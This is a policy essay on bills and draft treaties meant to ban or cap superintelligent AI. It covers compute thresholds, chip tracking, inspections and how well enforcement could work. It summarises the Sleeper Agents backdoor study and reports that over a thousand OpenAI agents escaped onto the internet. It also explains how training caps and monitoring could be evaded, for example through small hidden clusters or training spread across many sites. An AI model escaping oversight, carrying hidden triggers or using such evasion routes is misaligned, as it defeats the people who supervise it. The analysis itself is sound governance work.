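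A numerical threshold would be far more exact than "greatly accelerate", but people could still disagree about whether it had been met. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which it reaches when AI progress runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI's help is the plausible cause. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Days later Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read a new METR investigation of the company and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already (Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). The two assessments probably differed only by months.

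METR's investigation shows that an outsider can measure acceleration, at least with the company's cooperation. But it measured Anthropic's whole research operation, including its staff and chips. The same model might speed up a smaller laboratory much less, so acceleration isn't a property of the model alone. A law could instead restrict the activity, for example by requiring people to approve each experiment. A company knows whether it is letting AI run experiments unsupervised, even if it doesn't know how much the AI speeds up its research.

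Some of the other traits would cover narrow AI. In 2019 Pluribus, a program that only plays poker, beat professional players partly by bluffing, which is a form of deception. The drug-design model that produced candidate nerve agents in 2022 was also narrow. A court could exclude Pluribus by ruling that a trait counts only if it "could lead to" superintelligence, but if every listed trait counts automatically, Pluribus would be illegal. Legislators may, however, want the ban to cover the drug-design model.

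The list could also make safety research a crime. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They then tested whether standard safety training would remove the hidden behaviour, and it mostly didn't. A ban on possessing deceptive systems would make this research illegal unless the law exempted it. The drafters of the intrusion-software controls made the same mistake with security researchers and took years to correct it.

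Ordinary testing creates a related problem. If a company tests a half-trained model and finds a listed trait, it has proved that it possesses a forbidden system, so its lawyers may advise it to test less. Ignoring an obvious risk could itself count as reckless, which limits this incentive, but a rule protecting companies that promptly report and shut down such a model would encourage testing more reliably. Sanders and Casar want the new agency to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, but the retraining experiments suggest that removal often wouldn't last once somebody else had a copy of the model.

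Casar now seems interested in a narrower law. In November he posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. He also told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" against it would be an important priority for the new Congress. Reason points out that the existing bill mentions recursive self-improvement once, without defining it.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal definition

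Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already defined superintelligence in S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, it is AI that can work on its own for long stretches in open-ended settings, do at least as well as people in most cognitive domains, and perhaps change itself to escape human control. The performance condition is looser than in Sanders and Casar's bill, because matching people is enough, but the definition as a whole is narrower, because a system must meet all three conditions. It excludes a highly capable system that can't modify itself, whereas Sanders and Casar's bill would ban a system for self-modification alone.

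The vague definition does little harm in S. 2938, because no one can be imprisoned for building a system that meets it. A testing programme in the Energy Department uses the definition to decide what to look for. Developers' duties depend on compute instead. Those who train a model with more than 10^26 operations, a limit that the Energy Secretary can change with Congress's approval, must give the programme information before deployment or pay at least $1 million for each day of violation. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a favourable analysis from a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, notes that this information includes the model's data, weights and architecture.

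With that access, the government would run classified tests, attack the models' safeguards and commission outside assessments. The text on congress.wiki also directs the programme to help Congress determine whether AI could reach superintelligence or escape human control. The programme would also have to prepare options that include nationalization. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight.

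Hawley and Blumenthal would therefore measure first and legislate afterwards, while Sanders and Casar would ban first and let a department work out the details. S. 2938 has the more sensible order for a criminal law, given how poor the measurements are. Its weakness is that a year of study, which would do little harm if superintelligence is decades away, could be disastrous if it is two years away. If it is that close, a temporary pause makes more sense than a permanent ban with an uncertain definition.

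Other legislators have used similar wording. A 2025 Senate bill summarized by BillTrack50 would have set up a committee to study AGI and national defence. It defined AGI as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks, and contrasted it with narrow AI "designed for specific domains". That contrast depends on the designer's intention, so a general model built for one job could count as either. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. It is a private member's bill, and very few of those become law.

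### The case for the bill and its critics

The sponsors mainly argue that the companies are already losing control. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, says that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped onto the internet in July and exchanged tens of thousands of messages, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. It also quotes OpenAI's earlier promise to "halt further development" if its systems outran its ability to operate them safely, and says Meta and Anthropic had made similar commitments. Casar argues that no other industry gets to set safety limits according to its own tolerance for risk.

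Some of the industry's employees agree. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself. Scholz thinks the most likely result of the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

The July escape is good evidence that companies need outside supervision. It is weaker evidence for drawing the legal line at superintelligence, because the agents that escaped fell well short of the bill's definition of it. The escape supports the bill's precursor on hacking much better than it supports the performance ban.

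ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank, responded on the day of the September announcement, before the sponsors released the bill's text. Its president, Daniel Castro, said that more capable AI could speed up medicine and science and lower costs for families, that many of the worst risks were speculative, and that safety research should continue alongside development. These objections apply to any such ban, however well drafted. They are strongest against the pause, which would delay useful models immediately. The objection that the risks are speculative is weaker against the permanent ban than Castro suggests, because nobody can observe what superintelligence does until somebody has built it.

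The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the same dangers, also declined to endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said that the sponsors deserved credit but that "a more measured approach is necessary to get this right". Fortune thought the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats have since won both houses, as the law firm WilmerHale describes in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). But the bill expires with the old Congress in January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it, which would let them rewrite the precursor list.

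Castro's other objection is that China won't stop developing advanced AI just because the United States does. The bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements, but the American ban and pause wouldn't depend on them. Casar says people in the technology industry have opposed a mandatory pause without such an agreement. Steinhauser wants an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi Jinping, and Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, has called for one that covers basic inspections and safety standards.

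## Draft treaties that cap training compute, and how compliance would be checked

Researchers have already drafted several texts for the kind of verifiable deal that Steinhauser and Khanna want. Most cap the computing power used in training, which avoids arguments about human performance. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the most detailed one, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which has fifteen articles and a commentary on each. They work at MIRI and concede that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt it.

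The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. A technical body would organize inspections and adjust the limits, and either the United States or China could veto its decisions.

### Three limits on training

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No report or approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | The developer hands over its code, data and compute estimate in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve |
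| Above 10^24 | Forbidden, unless the technical body grants an exemption |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10^23 | Forbidden |

A run of 10^24 operations costs about a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. DeepSeek's V3 took more than three times as many, so the agreement would prevent anyone from training a model like it again. People could keep using V3 and every other model that predates the agreement. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were already above 10^24. Many are on private computers, where no government can recall them, so the 10^23 limit is meant to stop anyone from upgrading them much.

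Two engineers with the same plan should agree on which row of the table applies. The draft even includes a rule for operations on short numbers, which a developer counts either as they are or as their 16-bit equivalent, whichever gives the higher total.

In an emergency, the head of the technical body can also change the limits immediately for thirty days, after which both governments must approve the change. The Wassenaar members usually need months or years to change a numerical limit.

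### Definitions and gaming cards

The draft defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody can test a design for that ability, and the disempowerment clause in Sanders and Casar's bill has the same weakness. But the draft hardly relies on the definition. It presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so an inspector only has to prove that they exceeded the limits.

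Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI is "possibly too broad", since it might cover spellcheckers and image recognition. They kept it broad so that researchers couldn't evade it by inventing a kind of AI that doesn't use machine learning. The breadth does little harm in practice, because an ordinary spellchecker takes far fewer than 10^22 operations to train.

The drafters also admit that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so the draft adds up the speed of all the chips in a cluster, using Nvidia's H100 as the unit. Any cluster that is faster than 16 H100s combined, or has more than their total memory of 1,280 gigabytes, has to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many.

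Gaming cards are a harder case because the draft's definition of AI chips includes graphics processors and can extend to hardware that people repurpose for AI. Nvidia's RTX 4090 is a gaming card, and 48 of them are slightly faster than 16 H100s by the TPP measure in the export rules. An animation studio or a large gaming café with 48 RTX 4090s in one building might therefore have to register with an international agency.

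### What sixteen chips can do

At 40% of their peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second each, sixteen H100s do:

16 × 0.4 × 10^15 = 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second

An undeclared cluster of the largest permitted size would reach 10^22 operations in about 18 days and 10^24 in about five years. Scher and colleagues get 7.3 days and two years because they assume 8-bit numbers, which the chips process twice as fast, and 50% of peak speed. On either estimate, someone with such a cluster could pass the monitoring limit within weeks but would need years to pass the prohibited level.

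The five-year figure assumes that training methods don't improve. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, someone who waits two years could then train a model as capable as today's 10^24 FLOP model in about 200 days on the same chips.

Sixteen chips can also do a lot with existing models. By the earlier estimate, DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into a 32-billion-parameter model took roughly 3 × 10^21 operations. This cluster could run that many in five or six days, and the total is below the draft's reporting threshold.

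### Higher caps

Other drafts set the prohibition much higher. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*, proposed banning systems above a limit that the parties would agree on. A later plan by Miotti and others, *A Narrow Path*, gives figures. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose what they call a "Compute Pause Button", and the physicist Anthony Aguirre sets out caps in *Keep the Future Human*. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare the numbers:

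| Draft | Forbidden above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | Cap on speed (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | None |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None given | None given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 |

The highest and lowest caps differ by a factor of a thousand, which is a little over six years of progress at threefold a year. The gap is this large partly because nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take, and partly because the caps are meant for different purposes. Scher and colleagues want to keep new models below the frontier of 2025. Aguirre uses the cap only as a backstop against superintelligence and relies on licensing and lawsuits to control human-level systems.

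The two speed caps apply to running a model as well as training it, so they would limit the use of huge amounts of computing on each answer, which a training limit misses. Aguirre also counts the compute of any larger model that a developer distils from, which closes a gap in the EU's rules and the FRONTIER Act. A company that distils a competitor's model would have to find out or estimate that model's compute.

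Al Ramiah and colleagues considered using capability evaluations as the trigger but decided against it, because they can only test for dangers that somebody has thought of. They would use evaluations to adjust the cap instead. When a model reaches a given score with less compute than its predecessors needed, an expert panel would lower the cap. Evaluations are better suited to this than to deciding whether a developer is guilty, because a modest error would only set the cap slightly too high or too low.

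### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre defines AGI as a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, with a full AGI being strong in all three. Autonomy means carrying out long tasks without much human oversight. Generality means doing many kinds of task, including ones the developer didn't train for, and learning new ones. Intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best, or across a broad range of tasks if the system is general.

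The rules get stricter as a system has more of these properties. A system that is strong in one needs no permission for training. If it is strong in two, the developer must register the training run, and independent auditors must examine the system before release. If it is strong in all three, a national authority must approve the safety plan before training starts, and the developer must guarantee that the risk of major harm stays within a set bound. Developers of such systems would also be liable for any harm, even if they had been careful. They could avoid this strict liability by showing that a system is weak, narrow or passive.

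This gives companies a reason to build narrow AI, while a plain ban only encourages them to avoid detection. It also lets regulators treat a self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow, differently from a chatbot that only answers questions.

The definition is less successful at getting careful readers to agree on what counts as general. Aguirre lists MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and video games, as strong in generality, but the European Commission puts models that play chess or video games outside its general-purpose rules. Conversely, Aguirre lists image generators as narrow, while the Commission's criterion treats a large enough text-to-image model as general.

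The three properties are also hard to separate. Aguirre concedes that a large increase in one tends to increase the others, and that a very capable general system may be easy to turn into an autonomous one. A developer's claim that a model is passive may stop being true once a customer connects the model to other software.

### Tracking chips and finding hidden ones

All four caps depend on inspectors knowing where the chips are and how they are being used. Koopmanschap and Barten divide this work into tracking new chips, finding existing chips that their owners haven't declared, and checking that monitored chips are used within the rules. They don't ask whether any of the methods could distinguish a narrow training run from a general one of the same size. Most couldn't, because they measure chips, electricity or operations, and training a model on protein data can use as much of these as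 training one on English text.

A *chip registry* records who owns how many chips and where they should be, but not what anyone trains on them. It is practical for new chips, since production depends on TSMC, ASML and the three companies that make the fast memory the chips need. If tracking failed, governments could stop production at a handful of factories. No worldwide registry exists yet, and one would start with gaps. Using open sources, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think a closer search would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for.

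Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A building with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or water-cooled plants that look unusual for its size, while one with 1,000 can use the same rooftop chillers as a hospital or hotel. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container. One program that searches satellite images found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, roughly the demand of 10,000 H100s, and missed all the smaller ones. Electricity records have a similar limit, and an owner can avoid them by generating power on site.

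The size that satellites can find matters because of how quickly each cluster could break a cap. The times below assume 40% of peak speed:

| H100s | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^27 | Visible to satellites if nobody hides it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 289 days | 8 years | 790 years | No |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years | Rarely |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years | Mostly |
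| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 289 days | Yes |

A training cap of 10^27 FLOP is fairly easy to enforce, because breaking it within a year takes a data centre that is very hard to hide. A cap of 10^24 FLOP is much safer if it holds, but a developer could break it in a month with a cluster that looks from outside like the back of a hotel. If owners try to hide their facilities, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s would go undetected. They rely on public research, so intelligence agencies may do better. Satellite images also can't show whether a model is narrow.

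Existing stocks of chips are the main difficulty. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Under their timetable, governments would monitor clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Extending monitoring to clusters of 16 would take two years, and MIRI admits that inspectors probably can't monitor clusters that small reliably. Hidden chips should matter less as they wear out, provided that no new ones leak, but better training methods would make each remaining chip more useful.

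### Checking what the chips are doing

*On-chip mechanisms* could report a chip's location, restrict which other chips it may connect to, or make it stop after a set number of operations until a regulator sends new permission. They could show that a cluster stayed within its allowance. Aguirre thinks today's chips already have the hardware for a first version. In 2025, Scher and colleagues expected mechanisms that could withstand a capable government to take another two to five years to develop, with less secure versions possible within months. Both could be right, since a mechanism that is secure enough for a company that fears prosecution may not be secure enough for a state that owns the building. Counting operations doesn't reveal what the model is learning. A more advanced chip could sign a record of the code and data it used, which would help a great deal, but only if inspectors were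 allowed to examine that code and data.

*On-site inspection* is available now, at least in principle. Inspectors would stay at each facility, with cameras and instruments that measure electricity and network traffic. The officials who visited exported supercomputers in the 1990s had nothing comparable. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors can tell the two apart or install slow cables that make large training runs impractical. Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish because much of the work is generating answers, which a finished model also does. If inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing, the draft lets them demand that the owner switch the chips off. These instruments can show that training is under way but not whether the model is narrow.

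The draft also allows up to 20 *challenge inspections* of suspicious sites a year in any country, with access within 24 hours. The United States and China must both agree to each inspection, so either could block one on its own soil. The other country could still act on intelligence it had gathered itself, and the draft permits sabotage and military strikes on AI facilities as a last resort.

*Checks of declared training runs* come closest to separating narrow AI from general AI. A developer declares its code, its data and the amount of compute, and inspectors rerun part of the work on their own equipment. If they get the same result, that part of the declaration is probably true. They can also examine the data to confirm, for example, that a weather model was trained only on weather records. Researchers have proposed ways to do this without exposing trade secrets, but nobody has finished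 one that rival governments could trust. Data that includes language is harder to judge, since even a model trained only on computer code learns a good deal of English. The method also does not cover undeclared runs.

*Whistleblowers* can reveal what satellites and other instruments can't, because people usually know what they are building. An engineer could report, for example, that a supposed medical model was really a general one. Scher and colleagues would cancel secrecy agreements that stop employees from reporting violations, and offer asylum to those who report them and to their families. Countries could pass such protections immediately. Scher and colleagues also estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them. But a treaty can't rely on someone coming forward, and a small secret project has fewer people who might.

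### Narrow AI under each draft

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would leave most of today's narrow AI unrestricted because it takes little compute to train. Aguirre estimates that AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. That is roughly 2 × 10^20 operations, a fiftieth of the reporting threshold. But small general models would also be legal. With the inspectors' approval, a developer could train a model like Meta's smallest Llama 2 chatbot, which took 8.4 × 10^22 operations.

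The limit of 10^24 operations would also apply to large narrow models. The protein model ESM3 took slightly more than that, and the larger Evo 2 DNA model took more than twice the limit. Both models could stay in use, but their successors would need an exemption. The draft lets the technical body exempt safety tests, self-driving cars, medical technology and anything else that its head considers safe, subject to the two governments' veto. It gives no test for what qualifies, so a company planning a large protein model couldn't tell from the text whether the model would be exempt.

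Some of these categories are also less narrow than they sound. A self-driving car performs one task, but Aguirre points out that doing it reliably takes extensive knowledge of the world. He also thinks a company with a fixed compute budget might spend half of it on general training and half on a speciality, which would produce a model that is superhuman in one field and nearly human in most others. A medical model of this kind could save many lives, but it would also be easy to pass off a general model as one.

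An exemption for a narrow model also has to stay justified after training. Maiwald and colleagues filtered viral knowledge out of their protein models, but restoring it took at most 2.4 × 10^19 operations, far below the draft's reporting limit. An inspector could correctly approve a large narrow model, and its owner could broaden it a week later without telling anyone.

Aguirre's caps would leave almost every current narrow model legal. The protein model ESM3, for example, took about a thousandth of the 10^27 FLOP he would allow for training. The caps apply to every model, but he exempts narrow AI from strict liability and most of the licensing. He would still put an expert virology model under stricter rules, however narrow it was. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a single ceiling of 10^25 FLOP, which would also allow today's protein models. *A Narrow Path* would require a licence above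 the same figure and channel all frontier development through one international institution, so narrow AI would stay outside that system mainly by using less compute.

### Training spread over many sites

A developer could divide a forbidden training run among many small clusters. A hundred sites with 16 H100s each could reach 10^24 operations in 18 days if they could exchange results instantly. In practice they would take longer, because they have to send those results over the internet.

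The draft by Scher and colleagues handles linked computers better than the old computer export rules, which rated a network of servers by its fastest single server. It counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, share a fast connection or work on the same job, so a hundred linked sites would be illegal. They would be hard to find, because none would stand out from the air and the traffic between them could pass for ordinary business data. The draft tries to keep training across many sites inefficient by restricting research into it. The limit on memory has the same purpose, because small sites can't hold a very large model.

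### The case for a blunt cap

MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but developers only learn what a model can do after training it, when it may be too late to contain the model. It compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where it is sensible to brake. On this view, a limit is justified even if it also stops some harmless models.

Rivals can also agree more easily on a numerical limit than on a rule about what a model is for. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, which spared them arguments about the purpose of each test. If an AI treaty exempted medical models from any compute limit, American inspectors would have to judge whether a Chinese hospital's model was really medical, and each side would suspect the other of cheating. Inspectors who only count operations also need to see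 less of a company's data or a military's secrets.

These arguments are convincing for a short emergency halt. They are weaker for an agreement that might last decades, because the losses from blocking models keep growing. Going without a better protein model next year may be a small loss, but going twenty years without large scientific models would be a serious one. The exemptions are meant to prevent that, but every exemption brings back the judgements that the compute cap was supposed to avoid.

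### Whether the cap would hold

MIRI describes its limits as a gamble that nobody can build superintelligence with 10^24 operations and the methods that exist when the agreement starts. It expected the agreement to start in one or two years and training methods to keep improving until then.

The draft focuses on training because, in August 2025, existing models didn't seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. That assumption became harder to defend within a year, when, by GovAI's account, AI was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research with only high-level supervision. Scher and colleagues accept that once dangerous models exist, an agreement must also control how people run them. They expect this to require more intrusive checks and don't know whether it would work.

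Whether the cap can last depends mostly on the draft's restrictions on research. If training methods kept improving threefold a year, the limit would have to keep falling until inspectors were monitoring home computers, which Scher and colleagues regard as unacceptable. So they would also restrict research on better training methods for general AI and on more efficient chips. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organizations. The closest American precedent is the law that makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret as soon as anyone thinks of it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that law is constitutional.

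The treaty article on research exempts work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, if it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". This exemption relies on the distinction between narrow and general AI that the compute cap was designed to avoid, and that distinction is even harder to draw for an idea than for a finished model. For example, the Google researchers who introduced the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017 were working mainly on machine translation, and an official could easily have approved their proposal as a narrow application. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed for a given ability about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.
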